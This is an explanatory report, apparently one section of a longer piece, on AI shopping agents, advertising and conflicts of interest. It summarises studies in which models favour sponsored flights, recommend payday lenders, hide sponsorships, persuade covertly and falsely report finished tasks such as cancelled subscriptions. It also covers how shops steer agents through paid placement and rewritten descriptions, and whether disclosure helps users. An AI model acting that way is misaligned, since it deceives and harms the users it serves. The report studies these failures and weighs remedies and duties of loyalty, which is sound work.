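- **"I am an experienced trail runner."** A quarter of users click, and showing them the trail ad is worth 0.9 × $50 = $45. The road ad is the better choice for the others and is worth 0.4 × $30 = $12. The average is $20.25.

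The auction picks the first suggestion. Each advertiser then pays for the loss its participation causes the others, so advertisers have no reason to misstate what a sale is worth to them.

The winning question also seems helpful to the runner. But the $24 is its value to the advertisers, and the runner's interests count only if they make a valuable sale more likely, so a question that would lead the runner to buy an unadvertised shoe or keep the old pair for another year is worth nothing in this auction.

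The result can be much worse if advertisers bid first for the question and then separately for the ad, because an advertiser profits most when it has little competition after the user answers. Bhawalkar and colleagues construct a market in which one question would reveal exactly what each user wants, but two almost equally suitable sellers would then bid away their profits competing for the ad. The advertisers together therefore offer more for a question that reveals nothing. There is no upper limit on how much value such an auction can waste.

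The paper is theoretical and warns that letting advertisers steer conversations requires "utmost care". It makes no claims about the plans of its authors' employers, which include Google, but mentions that Perplexity, an AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up prompts. Most popular search engines have policies that keep commercial interests out of their suggested searches, with some exceptions.

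An outsider could see which question won the auction and, if the platform labels sponsored questions, that someone paid for it. An auditor would need the platform's list of candidate questions and the bids to find out whether a more useful question had lost.

A seller may be able to use a user's answer even when the agent's question was fair. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for a consumer based on a description of that person. They argue that sellers can infer how much a buyer would pay from what the agent passes on, even if the agent never mentions a budget. For example, if a user says that the headphones are for weekly business flights, the agent can find a more suitable pair, but if it repeats this to the shop, the shop may use it to charge more.

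### Proposals that favour a sponsor

An agent that recommends products has more ways to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families on conflicts between a user and an advertiser. Most tests concerned flights. The model's instructions encouraged it to favour sponsored airlines but didn't require it to, and the sponsored flights cost much more. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular brand couldn't explain the results.

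The table lists the seven conflicts. The last two tests used ten of the models.

| The choice the model faced | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Recommend a cheaper flight, or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price | 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time |
| Book the unsponsored flight the user requested, or bring up a sponsored one | Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
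| Describe both flights evenly, or flatter the sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsored flight in about 95% of descriptions, Claude 4.5 Opus in almost none |
| Disclose the sponsorship, or leave it out | Models left it out 65% of the time on average |
| State an unfavourable price, or leave it out | Models left it out 21% of the time on average, with the highest rates mostly among weaker models |
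| Just solve a maths problem, or also promote a sponsored study service | All ten solved it, but seven sometimes promoted the service too |
| Help someone in financial trouble without naming a sponsored payday lender, or recommend the lender | Nine of ten recommended the lender at least 60% of the time |

Travel companies are entitled to promote their partners, so it is fair for a model to mention a sponsored flight. That doesn't justify hiding the sponsorship from someone who takes the recommendation for neutral advice. The models' instructions don't justify recommending the payday loans either, because they said to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of replies, so a model can follow such instructions without harming the user.

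The same model recommended the expensive flight only 28% of the time in the first test, one of the lowest rates, but when it brought up a sponsored flight in the booking test, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A model can therefore protect users' money reasonably well without telling them what they need to know to judge its advice.

Users who seemed richer got worse advice on average. Models recommended the sponsored flight to them 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poorer. Only eight of the 23 models recommended it to poorer users more than half the time. The richer users never agreed to pay more for the same trip, even if they could more easily afford it. Some models recommended the sponsored flight to users who could afford only the cheaper one, at an average rate of 21%.

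Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though some still did so fairly frequently. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, often more than 90% of the time. Instructing a model to serve the user therefore doesn't guarantee that it will. These models are about a year old, and the tests treat flights as differing mainly in price, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents or for products that differ in other ways.

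Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so an auditor who checked only for accuracy would have passed every model they tested. An auditor could notice a missing price, but would need to know about the commercial arrangement to notice a missing disclosure. The researchers could choose the sponsors because they wrote the instructions themselves. Someone auditing a live travel site can't choose the sponsors, and may not be able to tell whether the site recommended an expensive flight for the commission or for the better departure time.

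Auditors have an easier task when they already know where the conflict of interest lies. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) tested whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favour themselves when users ask which AI system to use. It was clear which answer would suit each company without seeing any secret contract. Outsiders can also send the same request as an apparently rich customer and as an apparently poor one, then compare the replies. To find out whether an agent left a cheaper flight off its list, they need their own list of flights.

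### What moves an agent's own choice

When an agent buys something itself, a shop can influence the user's purchase without persuading the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to measure what such agents respond to. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and chose one for a typical customer. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of each change separately.

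The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The first row is calculated from the paper's estimates, and the paper reports the other rows directly.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
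| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored, which suggests that they discount advertising somewhat. But sellers usually pay for a better position as well as the label, and the estimates imply that a better position still makes the agent more likely to choose a product. If an ad moved a product from the bottom row to the top, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it an estimated 25% of the time despite the label.

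The platform decides which product gets the "Overall Pick" label, so an agent that treats the label as independent evidence of quality lets the platform strongly influence what it buys. Sellers can also influence agents through product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing features, that product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by 23.6 percentage points.

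Telling the agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect on their choices. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. In a later report on the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Sponsored labels still lowered a product's chance of being chosen, and platform endorsements still raised it.

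More recent research suggests that reasoning helps with some of this. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected agents' choices mostly when the agents used little reasoning. But *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that extra reasoning changed which nudges worked on six leading models, without making the models immune.

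### Shops designed to influence agents

Real shops use several steering techniques at once. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces, each in two versions with identical requests, products and prices. Exactly one product was best for the user. One version had no steering, and the other combined eight common techniques, including paid placement, preselected extras, low-stock warnings and costs that appear late in the purchase. Across models from five families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% with it.

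Paid placement was the most effective technique when used alone. In one test, the researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Since they had already opened it in most runs before the move, the better slot must have changed how they judged the product as well as whether they saw it.

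Stronger models did better until the shop became large. With about 70 products, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best one in 52% of steered runs when it used little reasoning and in 90% when it used a lot. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, the high-reasoning version succeeded in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered ones. In each steered run, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Reasoning seems to help an agent compare the products it has seen, but not to make it look at enough of them.

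A platform can also slant the evidence it gives the user's agent. *The Illusion of Choice* tested a system that finds documents and uses them to answer questions. The researchers planted misleading sources and told the system to reframe the evidence strategically. In an artificial task with known correct answers, this reduced accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents deciding on someone's behalf. The experiment combined planted sources with slanted explanations, so it can't show how much a shop would gain by only emphasising a product's good points. The results suggest that an agent can partly protect its user from slanted evidence, but not enough to rely on.

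This kind of steering is the easiest to test from outside, because an auditor can build a mock shop and send agents through it without the developer's cooperation. Comparing steered and neutral versions of the shop shows whether an agent chose badly because of the shop's techniques or because it couldn't do the task. In a real shop, however, the auditor can't turn off the ranking and repeat the same purchase. If the platform has slanted its explanations, the auditor also needs the original product information to find the slant, because the agent's log will show only sensible reasoning from the evidence it received.

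### Who the agent thinks it works for

A developer can influence what an agent buys without naming a product or a sponsor. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), a second study by Wadi and Ma that Li cites, varied whom the shopping agent acted for and reports that assigning the agent a role leads to bias over sponsored products. The same model may therefore make different purchases depending on whether the developer describes it as the shop's assistant or the customer's.

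An auditor with access to the underlying model can test this by changing the role and repeating the task. But a live product's instructions are usually hidden, and its public description may call it "your personal shopper" whatever role they assign. An outsider could compare the product's purchases with those the same model makes in each role. A close match with one role would suggest that the product was given that role, but wouldn't prove it, since the developer may have changed the model in other ways.

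### Steering that nobody planned

Some of these effects look like accidents. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns. Neither developer would obviously gain from that. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A seller could have lost customers overnight without anyone at Google deciding anything about shopping, and an audit of the preview would have been out of date.

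The order of the user's words can bias what an agent buys. In the large CAVEAT shop, users asked for a product that was best on two features, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, without ranking them. The agents bought the best product they had seen for whichever feature came first in the request in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. They explained that the user wanted to prioritise the first feature, although the user had not said so.

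Companies can profit from an agent's biases even if nobody chose those biases. Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which platforms rank products and sellers write the descriptions. Without any agreement between them, both learned to exploit known biases in AI shopping agents. Platforms put products in the positions that agents favoured, and sellers used descriptions that made agents more likely to buy them. Together they harmed consumers more than twice as much as they would have if their strategies had not reinforced each other. The simulation shows how such harm could arise, not how common it is. If it does occur, investigators looking for collusion could find none even though consumers were being harmed.

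Experiments alone can't establish what a developer intended. A test can show that an agent favours its developer's own products, but the same result could come from an instruction, a reward for completed sales or a quirk of the training data. To tell these causes apart, an auditor would need the agent's instructions, its training rewards, the commission agreements and any internal tests. If the developer measured the bias in those tests and left it in place while profiting from it, the developer can no longer call it an accident.

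The user ends up with the wrong headphones in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Li, Epperson and colleagues reduced unplanned errors by making the agent settle what the user wanted before browsing and check its decision before buying. In the large shop, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success under steering from 0% to 80%. With the same procedure, Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, reached only 4.2% in the ordinary-sized shops, and 22.9% after further training. A developer can adopt such a procedure to make its agent serve the user, but has a reason not to if it earns a commission on the wrong headphones.

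## What users notice and whether telling them helps

Users might protect themselves from an agent's steering if they noticed it or were told about it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to reduce harm from conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The question is now practical for chatbots because OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that the ads reached roughly $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

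### An experiment with e-books

The best evidence about shopping comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored".

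One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and showed five books at a time:

- **Placement:** the chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot wrote the descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
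- **Persuasion with labels:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book subtly enough that nobody would notice.

The last two columns of the table show how many people later kept their book instead of taking a dollar, before and after they learned about the sponsorship.

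| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book before learning | Kept it after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

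A good position on the search page barely changed how often people picked a sponsored book from the 20% expected by chance. Moving from a search page to a chatbot didn't add much either. The rate rose much more when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and the increase was similar for all five models.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the way they described the other books better predicted what people chose. People were most likely to pick the sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. The researchers didn't assign these tactics, so the link may not be causal. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims about the sponsored books.

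The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as likely as the others to suit the reader, and the study doesn't show that anyone got a worse book. All five groups were about equally confident that their choice was a good fit. The experiment measures how often a chatbot can change people's choices, and open persuasion did so for about 41 people in every hundred. A real sponsor might promote the books with the highest profit margins, which could leave readers worse off, or target readers who would like the book anyway.

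### What people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and is zero for anyone who reported no bias. Only 22% of the persuasion group reported bias, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time.

When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, 15% of users reported bias, which is not significantly different from the figure of about 11% in the two placement groups. Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive, partly because it had to write descriptions of similar length for every book. A developer who hides the steering therefore loses some sales, but concealed persuasion still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone.

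The 35.1% for the labelled group may understate how many people saw the labels. The researchers asked about bias, and someone who saw the word "Sponsored" could reasonably have considered it ordinary advertising and answered "no". *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an older, smaller experiment that measured more directly whether people notice ads. In it, 179 people used chatbots, some of which worked advertisements into their answers. Even with an advertising disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. A chatbot that honestly answers the question "Is anyone paying you to recommend this?" might therefore inform people who would never open a settings page.

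When sponsored books were labelled, 55.5% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% without labels. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so we can't conclude that labels do nothing. The two groups also took part in different rounds of the study, with the labelled group about two weeks later. At face value, the difference means that the warning and labels together removed about a seventh of the chatbot's influence.

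### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

People sometimes accept a recommendation without really wanting the product. To test for this, Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their chosen book for a $1 bonus. Someone who had only gone along with the chatbot would presumably take the money. The persuaded groups kept their books at least as often as the other groups, so they seem to have valued the books no less. But most people in every group took the dollar, so few were very attached to their choice.

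The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same swap again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, by 3 with chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1 with search. These drops are measured across everyone in a group, but only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the persuasion group, 26 of about 152 did, or roughly one in six, while five people switched the other way. The figures also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider, so the share who gave up a sponsored book may have been higher.

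One reading is that most people who had kept their book endorsed the choice. They knew by then that the chatbot had pushed it on them and they could back out freely, yet five in six still wanted it. On this reading, the chatbot relied on people's ignorance, but most would not have refused the book if they had known.

The other reading is that the disclosure came too late. By then people had read one enthusiastic description and four dull ones, and had chosen a book, and choosing something tends to make it more attractive. Learning that the chatbot had undersold the other books didn't tell them what those books were like. They could exchange their book only for a dollar, not for one of the others, so a reader who would have preferred a different novel could still sensibly keep the one they had.

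The experiment doesn't settle which reading is right, but the results from the labelled group give some support to the second. If these people had learned what they needed to know from the warning and labels, the later explanation should have changed few minds. Instead, the keep rate fell by 5 points, as it did in the groups without labels. A fairer test of endorsement would let people choose again from the same five books with the catalogue's own descriptions.

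### Labels and statements of intent

A label can help only if it gives people information they don't already have. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that was instructed to use facts to persuade them of a particular side, without revealing this aim.

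People moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale when they saw a prominent AI label, and 12.6 points when they saw no label. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a label saying who had written a policy message made no significant difference to how far the message changed participants' views, even though almost 95% of them believed the label.

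A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their views moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early.

This halved the chatbot's influence, whereas the warning and labels in the e-book experiment reduced it by about a seventh. The content of the disclosure may explain part of the gap. A "Sponsored" label marks the promoted book, but much of the e-book chatbot's influence came from how it described the other four, which carried no label. A card saying "This assistant has instructions to make the other books sound less appealing" would have alerted readers to that. Nobody has tested such a card on shoppers, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways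 for a direct comparison. The card that was tested also combined three pieces of information, so we don't know which of them mattered.

Participants who saw the card also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and favoured tougher penalties for it. The card may have worked because it was so damning. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the discloser is lying on purpose. A company is more likely to write "We may earn a commission", and has good reason to avoid anything stronger.

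A vague warning can make people trust a chatbot less without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The study can't rule out a small benefit, but a headphones buyer warned about commissions could likewise become a little more suspicious of the agent and still buy the $190 pair.

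### Nudges that people know about

An agent also influences people through defaults, such as a protection plan already in the cart. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a default still works on people who know about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. For five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, the form had either "prolong life" or "avoid discomfort" selected in advance.

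Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of 17 points. Among those who learned about the defaults before they started, the gap was about 10 points. The researchers told the first group about the defaults afterwards and gave them a new, blank form. Their answers still differed by 11 points depending on which default they had seen first. Participants also knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat theirs as advice. They were well educated and the decisions weren't real, but the result suggests that a default can shape what people want as well as save them the effort of changing it.

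Later research also mostly finds that disclosure doesn't weaken nudges. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that nudges changed behaviour more when they were transparent. In *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022), people complied more with online defaults when the designer volunteered an explanation. In *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a field experiment, a message about the nudge's healthy purpose didn't reduce fruit sales, but the message left out the fact that the shop had rearranged its products.

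A canteen that wants to sell more fruit can therefore be open about its methods. People may go along with a disclosed nudge because they share its aim or appreciate the honesty. The same response is less reassuring when the nudge serves someone else's interests. If honesty earns trust, an agent that explains why it added the $15 protection plan might sell more plans than one that says nothing, and the buyer would know about the influence without being any better protected from it.

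### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

So far, people's knowledge of the influence has changed but the influence itself has not. When advisers are human, disclosure can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and estimated its value, with advice from other students who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. The table summarises the full results from Cain's dissertation of the same name. The jars held $18.16 on average.

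| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. They made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in earnings was only borderline significant. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The same researchers found further support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

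The coin experiment has a flaw. People tended to underestimate the jars' contents, so inflated advice could bring them closer to the truth and discounting it could make them less accurate. A second experiment in the dissertation used local houses, which people could judge better and which had sold for about $190,000 on average. The advisers' average suggestion was around $204,000 with aligned incentives, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Advisers again inflated their advice more when they disclosed the conflict, even though they had to write out the disclosure by hand and worked with the same person for four rounds.

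Something similar could happen with an AI agent, even if it doesn't feel licensed to mislead anyone. If a developer trains an agent to complete sales and labels reduce those sales, the training will favour whatever wins them back. In the e-book study, the chatbots used almost the same tactics with labels as without them, which is mildly reassuring, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But those chatbots followed fixed instructions and received no reward for sales. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot couldn't adapt either, because it had no information about which disclosure people had seen. So neither experiment shows how a commercial agent would change after a disclosure rule came into force.

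Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Cain notes that people often feel obliged to satisfy another person's interest once everyone knows about it. A user who reads that commissions keep the agent free may feel stingy for choosing a product that pays no commission.

### What to disclose, and when

Labels and statements of interest appear before the user chooses. An agent can also show the options it rejected, send a receipt after the purchase or make the purchase easy to undo. Most of the evidence on these measures is indirect.

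| Form of disclosure | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a product | Small and uncertain effect on e-book choices; many people miss ad disclosures | Labels that also cover how the agent describes the alternatives |
| Statement of whose interests the agent serves | Halved political persuasion when it quoted the instructions; made human advice more biased | Shopping, everyday wording and repeated exposure |
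| List of rejected options | A request for a comparison table nearly stopped models from recommending sponsored flights | Whether people read such a list and choose better |
| Receipt after purchase | About one in six persuaded readers who had kept their book gave it up | Receipts for real purchases, which people may not open |
| Easy reversal | After an explanation, most persuaded readers who had kept their book still declined a free swap for $1 | Reversal with a fair view of the alternatives |

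#### A list of rejected options

*Just Ask for a Table* repeats Wu and colleagues' test, in which models recommended expensive sponsored flights. When the user added a one-sentence request for a comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 across ten open models and disappeared in two OpenAI models. But the test measured only the models' recommendations and involved no human shoppers.

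A list of alternatives won't help much if the agent can undersell everything on it. In the e-book study, people could see all five books on the screen, yet most chose the sponsored one when the chatbot wrote the descriptions, compared with about a quarter when the descriptions came from the catalogue. An agent should therefore fill the table with prices, weights and return terms from the sellers' own data, and briefly say why it rejected each option. The headphones buyer would also need some way to learn about pairs the agent left out of the table, such as a count of the excluded products and the rule used to exclude them.

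#### A receipt after purchase

A receipt can state the price, the seller, any commission and the deadline for returns. It does not interrupt the user, and it suits routine purchases the user has already agreed to. But the e-book study and the medical forms both suggest that it is a weak remedy for steering, since most of the influence remained after people were given a full explanation.

Explaining earlier may help a little more. When everyone in the medical study eventually filled in a form with nothing selected, the gap between the two default groups was about 8 points for people who had known about the defaults from the start and 11 points for those who had just found out. That difference is too small to settle whether timing matters. The stronger reason to disclose a commission early is that the user can still ask for other options, get a second opinion or leave.

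#### An easy reversal

Being able to reverse a purchase helps people who regret it for any reason, including reasons the developer didn't think to disclose. Both studies made reversal about as easy as it can be, and easier than returning a real product. Once participants knew about the influence, they only had to click on the dollar or fill in the new form. Even so, most of the persuaded readers who had kept their book still kept it, and most of the defaults' effect remained.

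Neither study separated the effect of easy reversal from that of the explanation that came with it. A useful experiment would give some shoppers free returns, others a full explanation and others both. It should also let them switch to the product they had passed over, because a refund alone sends them back to the same agent to start again.

### Reports on what the agent did alone

In all of these experiments, a person saw the options or heard the advice before deciding. An agent that buys while its user is asleep removes that step. The shop may label the headphones "Sponsored", but only the agent reads the label. The user can't notice a one-sided description they never saw, and they won't see a warning on the agent's home screen if the app is closed. They learn about the purchase only from the agent's report.

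An inaccurate report therefore does more damage when an agent acts for the user than in a conversation. If an agent misstates the price of headphones, the buyer may spot the mistake on the product page. If it falsely reports that it has cancelled a subscription, as some of the agents in Liu's tests did, the user sees nothing that contradicts it.

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. "Detergent reordered, arriving Thursday" would be true even if Ines's agent had switched to a brand that costs twice as much and pays the agent's developer a commission. The agent should tell her about all three changes. If it sends the same message every month, she will stop reading it, so an unusual order should look different from a routine one.

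The agent's own account is a poor basis for such a report, since an agent that misread a cancellation page may repeat the error in its summary. Taking the facts from the shop's confirmation and the card statement is safer, as is saying "I couldn't confirm this" when there is no confirmation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose depends on what the company behind the chatbot chooses to report, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Reports on purchases are easier to audit than statements of purpose because an auditor can compare them with orders and payments.

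## Loyalty: whose interests the agent must serve

Ines can learn from an audited report what her agent bought, what it cost and who earned a commission. But the agent may still have chosen the detergent because of the commission. Whether it should have is a question of loyalty, which means acting in the user's interests rather than those of the developer, a platform or a seller.

### Obedience, honesty and competence are not enough

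Suppose the headphones buyer tells the agent to find a wireless pair for up to $200 and to ask before paying. The agent finds three pairs, describes them accurately and mentions that its developer earns a commission on the $190 pair. It recommends that pair and waits for approval. It has obeyed its instructions, told the truth and searched competently. But if it recommended that pair over the $130 one because of the commission, it has put a seller's interests ahead of the buyer's.

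A loyal agent can still give users good reason to object, even though it isn't working for anyone else. It may misread a compatibility chart and order a pair that won't connect to the buyer's phone. It may ignore the request for a wireless pair because it rates wired ones as better value, or falsely claim that the $190 pair has sold out to stop the buyer from overspending.

The law of human agents similarly separates duties of performance from duties of loyalty. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) explains that agents' duties of performance to the principal, the person they act for, include being competent, staying within their authority and passing on important facts. The law punishes a breach of loyalty more severely. For example, a principal who sues over disloyalty needs to show only that it was a substantial factor in a loss, not that the loss would otherwise never have happened.

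DeMott also discusses a case where the agent and the principal want the same result. The owner of a racehorse pays a jockey $500 to ride it. A gambler who has bet heavily on the horse promises the jockey $5,000 if it wins, and neither tells the owner. The horse wins, but the jockey has still been disloyal, because the owner may have wanted to spare the horse for later races, and the side payment could have affected how the jockey understood the owner's instructions. A commission could similarly affect how an agent interprets a request for "the best pair".

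### What human agents owe

The standard summary of US agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A Restatement isn't a statute, but courts often rely on it. Agency arises when one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. DeMott adds that a legal agent can change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract. Stockbrokers and estate agents can do this, but a garage mechanic can't. A delegated AI agent that places orders resembles the broker in this respect, while a chatbot that only gives advice is closer to the mechanic.

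The table applies the main duties to someone hired to buy headphones. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the section that the duty to inform comes from.

| Duty | What the law requires | Headphones example |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit throughout the relationship | Recommend the pair that suits the buyer best |
| No side benefits | Take nothing of value from a third party in connection with the work | Refuse the seller's commission |
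| No dealing for the other side | Don't deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party | Don't act as the shop's salesperson too |
| Confidentiality | Don't use or share confidential information for anyone else's purposes | Don't tell the shop how much the buyer would pay |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Ask before paying |
| Information | Make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want | Say that the shop won't take back the $110 pair |

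An agent's authority depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants when it acts. That authority ends if circumstances change and the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If a human shopper were sent to buy sneakers with 30-day returns and the shop made the sale final, the shopper would probably have to check with the customer, but a signed payment mandate would still be valid. Kolt notes that agents must sometimes ask the principal to clarify an instruction, though asking is burdensome and reduces the value of delegating.

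#### When consent excuses a conflict

The principal can agree to something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as a commission. This consent counts only under certain conditions:

- The agent acts in good faith and deals fairly with the principal.
- It discloses every fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It can leave out facts that the principal has indicated they already know or don't want to know.
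- The consent covers a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

Disclosure alone therefore doesn't excuse a conflict. A buyer who reads about the commission and says nothing hasn't necessarily agreed to it. Even a buyer who knowingly approves the $190 pair hasn't given valid consent if the agent left a better pair off the list because its seller paid no commission. The agent had to mention that pair because it would reasonably affect the buyer's judgment.

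The exception for facts the principal doesn't want to know would suit Ines. She could tell her agent not to bother her about commissions on detergent. But the exception would apply only if she indicated this, and never opening the agent's records is weak evidence that she has.

These rules support part of the claim that knowledge separates empowering agents from harmful ones, since they treat consent as invalid without the relevant facts. But they also require the principal to agree and the agent to deal fairly, and knowledge can't satisfy either requirement. An agent that discloses everything and then makes the buyer feel guilty for hesitating may not have dealt fairly.

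### The case for applying these duties to AI agents

Kolt argues that AI agents should have a general duty of loyalty because users may not know that a conflict of interest exists and can't write instructions that anticipate every way an agent might act against them. The headphones buyer, for example, wouldn't think to tell the agent to include pairs whose sellers pay no commission. The duty makes such instructions unnecessary.

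Human agents are usually disloyal out of self-interest, and Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents have interests of their own. But profit-making companies build them, so an agent can neglect its user's interests even if it has none itself. One remedy Kolt considers is to presume that an agent has been disloyal unless it can explain and justify its conduct. This would help auditors, who often can't see a company's commission agreements, because they wouldn't have to prove that a commission caused a bad recommendation.

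*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts the user's interests first. Under this proposal, developers should remove clear conflicts and tell users prominently about the others. Users or auditors should be able to see what the system is trying to achieve, and users should preferably be able to adjust how it balances price, speed and privacy.

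Aguirre and colleagues also think loyalty could be good for business, because people share more with an assistant they trust, which helps it serve them better. They suggest that an AI assistant could be even more loyal than a doctor or lawyer because it has no salary or pride to protect. The software does lack these interests, but the company that trains it has revenue and a reputation to protect.

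### Objections to a duty of loyalty

#### Software is not a legal agent

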